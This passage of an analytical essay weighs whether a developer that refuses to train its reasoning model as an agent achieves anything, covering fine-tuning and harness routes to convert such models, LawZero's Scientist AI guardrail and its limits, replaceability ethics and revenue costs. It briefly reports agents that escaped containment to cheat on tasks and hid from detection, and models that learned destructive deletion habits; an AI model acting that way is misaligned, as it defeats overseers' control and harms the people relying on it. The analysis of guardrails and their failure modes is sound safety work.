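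Four doctoral students made the examples by working with GPT-5 in a command-line harness called SII CLI. They took 60 tasks from the real work of programmers and researchers and 18 from GitHub pull requests, and repeated each until it succeeded. The trajectories average 42,400 tokens and total about 3.3 million. On AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks in programming and research, the fine-tuned model scored 73.5%, up from 45.1% before fine-tuning. The other models in the comparison scored between 11.9% and 27.5%.

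GLM-4.5, the model that Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned for LIMI, was already thoroughly agent-trained. Besides including agent trajectories in mid-training, its developers had trained a separate expert model for agent work and distilled it into the final model along with experts in reasoning and chat. GLM-4.5 resolved 64.2% of SWE-bench Verified before the LIMI fine-tuning. LIMI therefore shows that 78 examples can draw out skill that a model already has, but not that they can create it.

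A second result in the paper supports this reading. The same 78 examples raised GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller model in the same family, from 17.0% to 34.3%, still well below what GLM-4.5 scored with no extra training. The agent's performance depended heavily on the model Xiao and colleagues started with.

The 28-point gain should be treated with some caution, even as a measure of elicitation. The same research group built AgencyBench and SII CLI, and LIMI's four lead authors all co-authored the benchmark. The model was trained on trajectories from SII CLI and then tested in it. The paper's example of a good query, a program that plays the board game Gomoku, is also one of the ten benchmark tasks. That may only be a careless choice of example, but with so few tasks, even one overlap would matter.

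The gain is much smaller on tests from outside the group. Xiao and colleagues report a rise from 43.0% to 57.2% on what they call generalization benchmarks, but these averages include AgencyBench. The seven outside scores alone average 42.1% before fine-tuning and 45.6% after. Without SII CLI, the average on the same seven tests rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%.

The harness seems to have lowered GLM-4.5's scores on the outside tests, since the model did better without it. Some of LIMI's effect probably comes from the model becoming familiar with SII CLI. That familiarity might also explain why other datasets helped so little. Fine-tuning GLM-4.5 on 10,000 coding trajectories raised its AgencyBench score to 47.8%, and two other sets left the score below where it started. Xiao and colleagues credit the careful choice of their 78 examples, but the other sets also came from different kinds of task,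 and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### Starting with little agent training

Experiments on models with little or no agent training are more informative about the exclusion. Qwen2.5-Coder is a useful case because Alibaba released it in late 2024, before coding agents became common on GitHub, and because it lacks tool-calling tokens. Slinko and colleagues used the 32-billion-parameter version as their student, and it gained more than 20 points on SWE-bench Verified from 5,000 successful runs. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) used 300,000 trajectories in which the agent never executed code, then 13,000 in which it did. The resulting model scored 62.2%, close to the much larger GLM-4.5.

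The pretraining data for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning contained almost no agent interactions. Singhal and colleagues gave the model 33 billion tokens of agent fine-tuning, with no mid-training, and it resolved 57.1% of SWE-bench Verified. Tripling the amount of fine-tuning data added only 2.6 points. So a model pretrained on almost no agent data can become a good coding agent, though 33 billion tokens is about 10,000 times as much data as LIMI used. The experiment doesn't show how little data would have been enough.

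The cleanest starting point of all is a model trained on no text about computers. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, and a twin trained on modern text with the same architecture and training compute. *Introducing talkie* gives an example of the pre-1931 model writing Python after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, the model wrote a decoder that shifts the letters back.

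The user ricdomolm fine-tuned both twins on the same 100,000 software trajectories. The pre-1931 model then resolved 4.48% of the 446 issues in a version of SWE-bench Verified, and the modern one resolved 5.75%, a difference of about six issues. This is close to the control needed to test for leakage, because the pre-1931 model's pretraining data could not have included agent logs. The result suggests that what the modern model learned from the web, including ordinary programming knowledge, gave it little advantage after that much fine-tuning.

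I am wary of applying this result to large models. Both twins were poor agents, and a difference in what they had learned might appear only in models strong enough to use it. The fine-tuning was also extensive, so the comparison gives little evidence about how large a gap would remain after brief fine-tuning. But it does show that trajectories alone don't make a good agent, since a weak model was still weak after training on a hundred thousand of them.

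### Three ways to convert a model

An outsider who wants to turn an excluded model into an agent can build a harness around it, fine-tune it on trajectories, or train it by reinforcement learning.

| Method | Access needed | Likely cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | An interface for sending questions | Usage fees and engineering time | The model keeps its habits |
| Fine-tuning on trajectories | Weights, or a hosted fine-tuning service | $2,000–9,000 for a 32-billion-parameter coding agent | The teacher's skill tends to limit the student's |
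| Reinforcement learning | Weights, test environments and a system for running many attempts | Perhaps 26 times as much as fine-tuning for equal results | It stalls if the model rarely succeeds |

A harness needs the least access to a model, and it can include tools made by a better agent. In *AgentDistill* (Qiu, Juan and colleagues, 2025), a strong agent solved tasks and saved the small programs it wrote. A language model turned these into general-purpose tools, which the researchers gave to weaker models without changing their weights. One of the weaker models was GPT-3.5-turbo, which outsiders can reach only through OpenAI's interface. Qiu and colleagues report that, with these tools, the weaker models performed about as well as a GPT-4o agent with ready-made tools.

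Their tests were questions about medical images and a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. These are short tasks, and when a program solves the puzzle, the model has little to do except call that program. A long software repair depends much more on what the model decides after each result. A harness can supply hints for those decisions too, as Qin and colleagues' harness did, but someone has to foresee where the model will go wrong. The developer of a closed model can also watch for this kind of use and cut off the account.

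Fine-tuning changes the habits themselves, and it has become cheap. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter coding agent made for about $2,000.

1. They told a teacher model that a randomly chosen function had a certain kind of bug, and the teacher changed the code, producing a patch $P_1$.
2. The teacher wrote a description of the change, in the form of a pull request.
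3. Starting again with only the description, the teacher tried to make the same change, producing a patch $P_2$.
4. They scored the second attempt by the share of the first patch's lines that it reproduced, $r = |P_1 \cap P_2| / |P_1|$, and used the score to select training data.

This method needs no test suite, so it can be used on any repository. Shen and colleagues found that stricter checking made very little difference at the scales they tried, which fits Slinko and colleagues' finding that even failed runs are useful. The $2,000 model resolved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified when it could read 32,000 tokens at a time, and 54.2% when it could read 64,000. With a budget of $9,000, the method matched Devstral-Small-2, a strong open-weight coding model.

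These prices cover generating the data and training the model, but not salaries or failed experiments. The next team can skip much of the work because a lot of the data is public. Shen and colleagues released 200,000 trajectories, and *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* came with 313,000. Fine-tuning on another public set, Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), raised Qwen3-32B by 23 points to 59.4%. Training costs grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in use, so a model ten times larger might cost tens of thousands of dollars to convert.

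That is far closer to the $5,000 for the invented model Alder than to the $4 million for Birch. But the conversion cost was defined earlier as the price of catching up with a comparable agent-trained model, which these projects may not have done. Kimi K2.5, a much larger model, scores about 15 points higher than the best of them on SWE-bench Verified. If those points are the expensive ones to gain, the published prices cover only part of the conversion, and nobody has measured the full cost for a leading reasoner.

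Reinforcement learning is the most likely way to close the rest of the gap, because a teacher's skill doesn't limit it. Shen and colleagues estimate that matching SkyRL, an earlier agent trained this way, costs 26 times as much with reinforcement learning as with their method. Reinforcement learning also requires isolated environments where thousands of attempts can run, and it can stall when the model almost never succeeds. Yu and colleagues' reasoner had a similar problem with tool calls. An outsider would probably fine-tune first and then use reinforcement learning.

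### Why filtered knowledge may be harder to restore

Leaving something out of pretraining can give lasting protection in other cases. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons from the pretraining data of several 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models substantially resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. A supporter of the exclusion might hope that a model pretrained without trajectories would resist agent training equally well.

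It probably wouldn't. If the 5,000 runs behind Qwen2.5-Coder's gain averaged 32,000 tokens, which Shen and colleagues say is a common length, they contained about 160 million tokens, roughly half of what the filtered models withstood. The comparison is loose because the two experiments measure different things, but the difference makes sense. Knowledge of biology consists largely of separate facts, and learning one often doesn't help a model work out the next. An agent's habits are more general, so a model that learns to run the tests before it submits can do so in every repository, using programming knowledge it already has. It can also practise on real software and find out at once whether it succeeded, whereas it can't discover a missing fact about a virus by trying again.

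Some agentic skills may be harder to add, because a model may need many examples to learn the rarer responses that long tasks require. The pre-1931 model's poor results also suggest that turning a model into an agent is hard when it lacks the knowledge that agentic habits depend on. But a developer that wants a strong reasoner can't leave that knowledge out.

The two kinds of filtering also share a weakness, since neither stops a user from supplying what the model lacks. The *Deep Ignorance* models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, and an excluded model can likewise follow a page of instructions on how to work as an agent.

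### Who would bother

The low cost of turning a reasoner into an agent matters only if somebody wants to do it. Kimi K2.5 and Inkling are capable agents with open weights that anyone can download for free. A person who spent $9,000 turning an average reasoner into a coding agent would usually end up with a worse agent than either of these.

People convert models into agents when the freely available agents don't suit them. The developers of *mini-coder* wanted agents that researchers could study without many processors, so they fine-tuned Qwen models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 400,000 trajectories. A company might want an agent that knows its own code. Shen and colleagues' method can produce one for about $1,300, though the company could just as well start from an existing agent. Someone might also prefer the excluded model because its licence is more permissive. None of these is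 much of a reason to choose an excluded model over the other available models.

A lead in reasoning that looks slight on single questions could be worth a lot over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the whole task, its chance of completing $H$ steps is $p^H$. Over 50 steps, an agent that is right 98% of the time succeeds in 36% of tasks, and one that is right 99% of the time succeeds in 61%. Real agents recover from some of their mistakes, so the true difference would be smaller. The Kimi-Dev experiment gives some reason to think that the lead would remain after a model is turned into an agent, since most of the final version's advantage as an agent came from better first fixes.

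Even then, conversion may not be the easiest way to use the lead. A customer could have an ordinary open-weight agent run the commands and send the difficult questions to the excluded model. Li and colleagues' hybrids, in which one version of a model wrote the reasoning and another wrote the tool calls, show that a simple form of this division of labour is possible. The customer would need only an interface and no training. The arrangement would be slower and might lose information between the two models, so someone with a valuable enough task might still prefer to convert the excluded model.

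The motive for conversion is therefore strongest when the world's best reasoning model is excluded and has open weights. This is fairly unlikely, because a developer with a large lead has commercial reasons to keep its weights private. If the weights are private, outsiders can't fine-tune the model or train it by reinforcement learning unless the developer sells that as a service, and a developer that does can refuse to accept trajectories as training data. If the developer publishes the weights, only one group has to pay for the conversion, since that group can release the resulting agent to everyone else.

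## What the exclusion still achieves when others train agents

Agents are cheap to make and free to download, so a developer can't keep them out of the world by declining to train them. Its exclusion may still be more than symbolic, because the developer might have other reasons for it.

### Six purposes

Leaked skill and leaked tendencies do different kinds of damage, and both differ from what happens when outsiders convert the model into an agent or use someone else's agent. Critics of the exclusion often treat all leakage as one problem.

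| Purpose | What defeats it | What doesn't defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Not building a dangerous agent oneself | Skill and harmful tendencies both leak in, and the developer runs the model in a harness | Other developers' agents |
| Having a trustworthy model to do science or judge agents' actions | Harmful tendencies leak in, even without skill | Leaked skill alone; outsiders converting their own copies |
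| Not giving others a stronger base for agents | Outsiders convert published weights, or train agents on the model's reasoning | Leakage into a model that outsiders can't train on or put in a harness |
| Slowing the field | Other developers soon produce equally good agents and trajectories | Leakage into the excluded model |
| Showing that a product without agent training is viable | Leaked skill, because the product's success may depend on it | Outsiders converting the model |
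| Keeping a commitment that others can join | Leakage that nobody can measure | Other developers' agents today; a small, measured amount of leakage |

Leaked skill may even help a model that judges agents, since a judge has to predict what a command will do. A leaked tendency is more serious, because a judge that had picked up a destructive habit, as Dang and colleagues' student models did, might approve an agent's deletions too readily.

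A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still strengthen other developers' agents, because others can train agents on the model's reasoning, as Kimi-Dev did with DeepSeek-R1's. To avoid this, the developer would also have to limit how much of that reasoning outsiders can see.

The exclusion is more likely to slow the field if the leading developer adopts it than if the tenth-best does, because the leader would be withholding more trajectories that other developers want to copy.

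### Scientist AI

A model that checks agents is useful only if somebody runs agents, so other developers' agents can hardly make it pointless. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI to help human scientists, check actions that agents propose, and help researchers build more powerful AI safely. Their design has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. They would prefer that nobody build highly capable general agents yet, but suggested the check as a pragmatic measure in case society does so anyway.

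Events in 2026 increased the need for a model not trained as an agent to check those that are. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. A company could have one agent check another, but if both had the same kind of training, the checker might have the same faults.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out a more formal version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They trace the danger to "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. A model may acquire it by imitating people, who have drives such as self-preservation, or by earning rewards for answers that people like. A developer could leave out agent training and still train a model in both ways, so Scientist AI requires much more than the exclusion.

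The system first converts its sources into statements about who said what. A web page claiming that a drug works becomes "this source claimed that the drug works", with the author and date attached. Direct measurements, completed computations and proofs can enter as facts. Whether the drug really works is an unknown, and the system has to estimate its probability. For a statement $y$ in context $x$, the predictor $Q$ aims at

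$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is the probability distribution it starts with and $D_n$ is the dataset of $n$ examples. On hard questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, as in a sketch of a proof. The predictor estimates how likely each is to be true and uses these estimates in its answer.

Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no update to the model and no choice between saved versions may depend on what happened after people received its answers. The developer can record those events as data for a later training run, but can't reward the current model for causing them.

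In use, a guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm if an action goes ahead, $p_1$, with the probability if the system abstains, $p_0$. It blocks the action if

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha.$$

Suppose an agent's command would raise the chance of serious harm from 0.1% to 1%. With natural logarithms, the left side is about 2.3, so the guardrail blocks the command if $\alpha$ is 2 and allows it if $\alpha$ is 3.

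If this design works, premise 3, that a developer can't keep agent records out of its data, is a much weaker objection to the exclusion. An agent's log would enter the data as a record that a certain system issued a certain command, which the predictor should explain rather than imitate. A predictor that judges agents would probably need such records. But the 2026 paper gives requirements for converting sources, not a finished algorithm.

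### LawZero's progress

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts its initial funding at $40 million, while TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports $30 million and a team of more than a dozen researchers. LawZero published its formal safety argument in July 2026. In October, Bengio (2026) wrote in an open letter for the news site Transformer that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to the work.

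LawZero's initial plan was to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. It needs that scale because, as Bengio told reporters at the launch, the guardrail should be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. So the guardrail could fail if agents improve faster than it does. It could also fail if the developers who most need it choose not to use it.

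### Two objections to Scientist AI

Bengio described to Wiblin a method for building an agent from the predictor, in which a loop turns the predictor's answers into actions. A software repair with fifty steps and ten possible commands to compare at each step would take 500 estimates, and the predictor would never need a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues accept that people can use the predictor inside an agent, and their proof doesn't cover the safety of the surrounding software or deliberate misuse.

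In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero says that separate, auditable code will handle any actions and that a guardrail will withhold answers that seem too risky. But someone with a copy of the weights could write different code and leave the guardrail out. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports Bengio's own warning that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands. LawZero could still trust its own copy, so this is mainly an objection to publishing the predictor, and much less to building it.

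The other objection is that the predictor may have learned agentic patterns from its data. It needs some internal representation of an agent's habits to estimate what the agent will do next. Labelling the data correctly doesn't guarantee that those habits never affect its answers about facts.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the harms they have in mind would take many false reassurances, all consistent with one another, or a few very large errors. Very few possible predictors would make such errors by chance, and training never rewards them for doing so. The paper proves that, under stated conditions,

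$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

To define $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues group the predictors that could exist at the start of training by how well they fit the training objective, then take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. As an invented example, if $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ are both small but don't prove it.

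The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ depends on starting with a randomly initialised predictor, which would almost never pursue a complicated goal. When LawZero launched, TRT World reported that open-source models would help train LawZero's system. If LawZero started with the weights of an agent-trained model, the predictor might already show goal-directed behaviour, and the argument would need a different defence.

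The proof also doesn't cover harm from an isolated honest mistake. One wrong approval could be enough to let an agent wipe a company's only database. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the model might hold beliefs it can't put into words, so the Explainer would never reveal them. Scientist AI shows that the exclusion can still serve a purpose when other developers train agents, but it is uncertain whether anyone can build a predictor that fulfils that purpose.

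### "If I don't, someone else will"

Some of the other purposes face an older objection. Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, discusses a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover notes that a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber could give the same excuse. Most people wouldn't take it seriously in those cases, but he thinks it is hard for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences to refute.

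Glover doesn't think it helps to reply by asking what would happen if every developer reasoned this way. He draws on the philosopher David Lyons's argument that a full description of an act has to include everything that affects its consequences. The question then becomes what would happen if every developer trained agents when others would do so anyway, and the answer is again that it makes no difference.

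Glover finds it more useful to look for the side effects of refusing. The scientist who refuses can do more useful research, while the person who takes the job might not have done anything useful otherwise. A refusal on principle can also influence colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against the work without looking hypocritical. A developer that refuses to train agents could use the computing power for a guardrail instead, and would have more credibility when it asked others to stop.

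Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When fewer people buy a currency, others lose confidence in it and stop buying too. Similarly, each developer that gives up agent training could make it easier for the next to do so, especially if developers can make their commitments conditional on one another's. But nobody knows how many developers it would take to start a spiral. Glover also grants that side effects sometimes favour taking the job, as they might for an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects.

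The scientist could instead refuse whatever the consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that people who act on it may keep themselves innocent while others suffer for it. That objection is serious if refusing makes the outcome worse for others. But if someone else would do exactly the same thing, a developer can refuse without making the victims any worse off.

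Replaceability may also affect how much blame people assign. The psychology paper *If not me, then who?* develops a model in which people judge someone's responsibility by imagining another person in their place and asking whether the outcome would have changed. The model predicts that people hold someone more responsible the harder they are to replace. By that standard, the leading developer of agents bears more responsibility than one whose agent has a dozen equivalents. However, the model describes how people judge, and they may judge wrongly. The course notes in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) say that someone concerned about fairness can object when a person doesn't do their part, even if this burdens nobody. A developer that called on others to stop while it continued to train agents would be open to that criticism.

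### Partial and delayed replacement

MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives a way to measure the effect of replacement. If a doctor at a charity would save ten lives a week and her replacement would save nine, she makes a difference of one life a week by taking the job. The same subtraction works for harm. Suppose a developer's agent would do harm $h$ each month for $T$ months. If the developer refuses, replacements arrive after $d$ months and do $r$ times as much harm. The exclusion then prevents

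$$h\left[T - r(T-d)\right].$$

The table uses invented values and a period of 36 months.

| Replacement | $r$ | $d$ | Harm prevented, in months of the original agent's harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and immediate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 0.9 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Complete but delayed | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Partial and delayed | 0.9 | 4 | 7.2 |
| Delayed but more harmful | 1.2 | 4 | −2.4 |

The excuse works fully only in the first row. AI developers are also less likely than MacAskill's workers to be fully replaced. He describes competitive careers with more applicants than jobs, so refusing a job only changes who gets it. A developer that trains an agent adds one to the market and may push its competitors to work faster. If it refuses, some of its customers would buy another agent, but others might go without one.

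A small effect still counts, even if nobody could detect it. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every villager's bowl, so no villager could notice any one bandit's theft. The villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. A developer whose agents slightly increase fraud or computer intrusions is in a similar position.

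One developer's refusal can lower the probability of a catastrophe that needs only one bad agent, though it can't prevent the catastrophe if another developer builds that agent. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of causing it. The total probability is $1 - 0.98^5$, or 9.6%. If one developer stops and the others carry on as before, the total falls to 7.8%, so the refusal removes almost all of that developer's 2 percentage points.

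### Leaving agents to less careful developers

That calculation assumes other developers don't change their behaviour. They might take the customers, staff and influence the developer gives up, and they might be less careful. In the example of a four-month delay over three years, the exclusion does net harm if the replacements are over 12.5% more harmful than the agent they replace.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two countries that each choose either a baseline strategy or a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks, both countries are likely to choose the faster strategy, even when both would be better off slowing down together. If the perceived risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may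 still race.

The model gives only limited support to the case against one developer refusing to train agents. It concerns countries, and it assumes that exactly one of them will certainly develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. A country that holds back can change who develops it and how carefully, but not whether it exists, because the model assumes another country will fully take its place. Several AI developers, however, can sell agents at once, and each can add to the total harm.

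In his open letter, Bengio rejects the argument that a company must build the technology before its less moral competitors do. He says each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally, and that none of them is ready to build it safely. The companies can't all be right, and each has a financial reason to believe its own claim. Still, one of them may be more careful than the rest, and its worry about less moral competitors would be legitimate. Bengio grants that people inside the leading companies have information and resources they can use for good.

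A developer loses less influence by refusing to train agents than by leaving the field. If it keeps building strong reasoners, it still has customers and a voice in discussions of safety standards, and it could sell a guardrail to people who use other companies' agents. How much influence it keeps depends partly on how much revenue it loses.

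## What the exclusion costs the developer that keeps it

A developer that builds only reasoners gives up the income from selling agents. Its reasoners may also end up worse, if practice with tools improves a model's reasoning. The exclusion will last only if the developer can withstand both disadvantages for years while its competitors' agents improve.

### Learning mathematics with an interpreter

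The most striking evidence that agent training improves reasoning comes from a mathematics model. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model to follow instructions and call tools, without teaching it to reason at length. The fine-tuned model solved 3.3% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics contest. After 510 steps of reinforcement learning with a Python interpreter, which let it write a program, read the output and write another, it solved 80.6%. Two models that other researchers trained from the same base, using reinforcement learning without tools, reached 45.2% and 50.4% after 2,000 steps.

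The comparison is imperfect because the text-only scores come from another paper, and Shang and colleagues used their own set of 42,000 problems. Their model could also still use its interpreter during the test, so some of its lead may come from having the tool rather than from better reasoning. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the best text-only method scored 60.4%, higher than the weakest method with tools, which scored 56.7%.

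Alibaba's finished version of the 14-billion-parameter model is a more useful comparison for judging the exclusion. Alibaba trained it on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning, and it scored 79.3% on AIME 2024 and 70.4% on AIME 2025, against 80.6% and 69.8% for Shang and colleagues' model, which had the interpreter. (Alibaba's model may have had some tool training too.) Shang and colleagues' model had a clearer advantage in efficiency, using about 37% fewer tokens per problem. Its training collapsed when they continued past step 510, and they suspect that their method can't take a model beyond a limit set in pretraining. If so, tools help a model reach its limit sooner, and a developer without them would mainly need more computing. That developer would also save some money by avoiding the tool calls, which can reach 45,000 per training step.

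A developer could recover much of this efficiency by making an exception for a sealed interpreter in mathematics training. Training with the interpreter breaks the exclusion as defined, but it didn't make the model better with tools in general. The model's score on a separate function-calling test fell from 63.1% to 60.8%. That test doesn't measure whether a model persists with a task or takes actions nobody asked for, so the developer would have to check for both separately.

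### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Most agent training has little to do with mathematics, and its effect on reasoning depends heavily on the method. The 6.91-point loss in *Agentic Critical Training* came from training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate an expert doing simulated household tasks. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 51.5% to 44.6%. When reinforcement learning followed the imitation, the model scored about as well as the original. In a third version, the researchers showed the model a situation and two possible actions, one from the expert and one from the model itself, and rewarded it for picking the expert's. This version scored 53.4%.

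The third method is a problem for a developer that wants to sell a guardrail, because a guardrail has to practise choosing between actions, and that practice also made the model a better agent. Its success at household tasks rose from 50.0% to 62.1%, although it only judged actions during training. The results varied a good deal between runs, but the gain was larger on unfamiliar tasks, from 39.3% to 59.5%. A developer may therefore have to choose between improving the model's judgement and keeping it weak as an agent.

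NVIDIA researchers ran a larger test for *PivotRL* (2026). They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that already reasoned well on each of four kinds of agent work separately, comparing imitation with a form of reinforcement learning that used the same demonstrations. The table gives the scores on AIME 2025, where the original model scored 86.0%.

| Agent training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
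|---|---|---|
| Customer service with tools | 76.3% | 85.6% |
| Software repair | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Terminal work | 21.6% | 82.9% |
| Web browsing | 85.2% | 85.8% |

Imitation lowered the model's average score by 9.83 points across eight tests of mathematics, science, coding, translation and similar skills. Reinforcement learning left the average almost unchanged, 0.21 points above the original model's. Much of the loss from imitation came from the terminal run. Without that run, the average loss on AIME 2025 would be 4.8 points instead of 19.7.

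The reinforcement learning worked as follows. The researchers stopped a demonstration partway through, let the model propose several next actions, and rewarded every action that a checker accepted, even if it differed from the demonstrator's. They kept only the points where some proposals succeeded and others failed, since the rest gave the model nothing to learn from. In an idealised form, training changes the original probability $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ of action $a$ in situation $s$ to

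$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is 1 for an accepted action and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ controls how cautious the update is. Accepted actions all become more likely by the same factor, while the relative probabilities of the rejected ones stay the same. Imitation, by contrast, pulls the model towards one demonstrator's exact words. The formula covers only the situations the model trained on, so the test scores are better evidence about what happens to its mathematics.

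These results suggest that careful agent training doesn't harm a strong reasoner, but they show little sign that it helps. A few of the tests had almost no room for improvement, as the original model already scored 98% on one set of mathematics problems. Smaller models with more to learn show some gains. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter base model either on mathematics alone or on mathematics and three puzzle games that required a series of moves. Adding the games raised its average on seven reasoning tests from 49.3% to 52.8%. However, about 60% of that gain came from a single test, which the researchers ran only once, and the model trained with the games also had more training.

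*Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) likewise reports that most agentic datasets improved an 8-billion-parameter base model on school mathematics and science questions. But almost any fine-tuning can improve a base model's answers to test questions, as the ACPBench result showed.

Competitors may be able to train agents without weakening their models' reasoning, so the exclusion may not produce the reasoning advantage its supporters might hope for. Li and colleagues found that reasoning and tool use interfere, but largely removed the interference by giving each skill its own small set of trainable parameters. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which removes the conflicting parts of the two skills' training updates, describes the trade-off as a failure of joint training rather than an inherent incompatibility.

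Xiaomi avoids much of the problem by training separate teacher models for agent work and for subjects such as mathematics, then distilling them into one model (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). A developer that keeps the exclusion could build only the mathematics teacher, but its competitors could build the same teacher and have an agent as well. The developer therefore shouldn't count on a lead in reasoning to make up for the sales it loses.

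### What a reasoner can sell

Customers can use a pure reasoner for hard scientific questions, code review, legal analysis or a second opinion on a plan. They ask it fewer questions than an agent would, because a person has to act on each answer. An agent also uses more text per job. Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter model used about 14,700 tokens per AIME 2024 problem, while a successful run on the office tasks described earlier typically takes 80,000 to 100,000. If a developer charged the same for every token, one office job would bring in about as much as six contest problems. The true ratio is probably lower, because much of an agent's text is material it reads, which developers usually charge less for.

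The loss of income depends on how much of the market agents take. Let $a$ be the share of a comparable developer's revenue that comes from agents, and $k$ the fraction of that agent revenue which the excluded developer can keep by selling answers to the same customers. Its revenue relative to the comparable developer's is then

$$1 - a(1-k).$$

With invented values of 50% for $a$ and 20% for $k$, the excluded developer earns 60% as much as the comparable developer. If sales of agents then double every year while other sales grow by 20% a year, after three years agents make up 82% of the comparable developer's revenue, and the excluded developer earns 34% as much. It could then be unable to pay for its next model, even if the exclusion seemed affordable when it was adopted.

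A guardrail is the most promising product because demand for it would grow with the use of agents. If it checks every action, a software repair with fifty steps automatically generates fifty queries. The price would have to be low, though, since few customers would pay more for the checks than for the agent.

Excellent reasoning could also sell for a high price on its own. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) finds that models with similar scores in mathematics, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, can differ considerably in agentic ability. A customer who needs only the answer to a mathematics problem has no reason to pay for agentic ability. But that customer can buy from a company that sells both, so a developer that refuses to train agents would have to offer better reasoning or a lower price.

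An organisation funded by governments or donors, such as LawZero, can keep the exclusion without matching other developers' sales, but it still has to pay for large-scale training.

### Using other companies' agents

AI companies also use coding agents in their own engineering, so a developer without them may do its research more slowly. It could let its staff use another company's agents without breaking its promise not to train any. That would protect its pace of research, but it would also make the developer dependent on a competitor and help fund the training of that competitor's next agent. The funding matters most if the developer adopted the exclusion to slow the field.

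A company's own use of agents also creates agentic data. If 1,000 engineers each started five agent runs a day for 250 working days, and each run took 80,000 to 100,000 tokens, the company would collect 100 to 125 billion tokens of trajectories in a year. The earlier estimate for signed agent commits on the public web was 2 to 7 billion tokens, and ROME's developers used about 300 billion.

Other developers train on such records. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes training data that included trajectories from its developer's own reinforcement learning runs. A developer that keeps the exclusion would have the same kind of material readily available, and its researchers might be tempted to use it whenever their model fell behind. Even without that temptation, agent-written code and working notes could get into the training data through the company's own repositories.

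The developer can prevent most of this if it acts when the data are created. It knows which accounts run agents, so it can store their logs separately and mark their commits, which is much easier than identifying agent-written code from strangers. It would also need a rule for agents that help build the training process. An agent that writes the program that scores a model's answers can affect what the model learns, even if none of the agent's text enters the training data.

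A stricter developer could ban agents from its offices. That would remove the source of the data, but it would slow the developer's research on top of the lost sales, and the ban would be hard to enforce once ordinary programming software came with an agent built in.

### The policy revision and pauses of 2026

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge when it revised its scaling policy in February 2026, and an executive gave competitors' progress as the reason. A developer that refused to train agents would hear the same argument from its own staff and investors every time a competitor released a better agent.

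The old pledge would have stopped development, whereas a developer that excludes agent training can keep improving and selling reasoners. The pledge was also conditional, so it cost little until the condition was met. The exclusion costs money from the first day, so a developer that adopts it has already shown some willingness to lose money over it.

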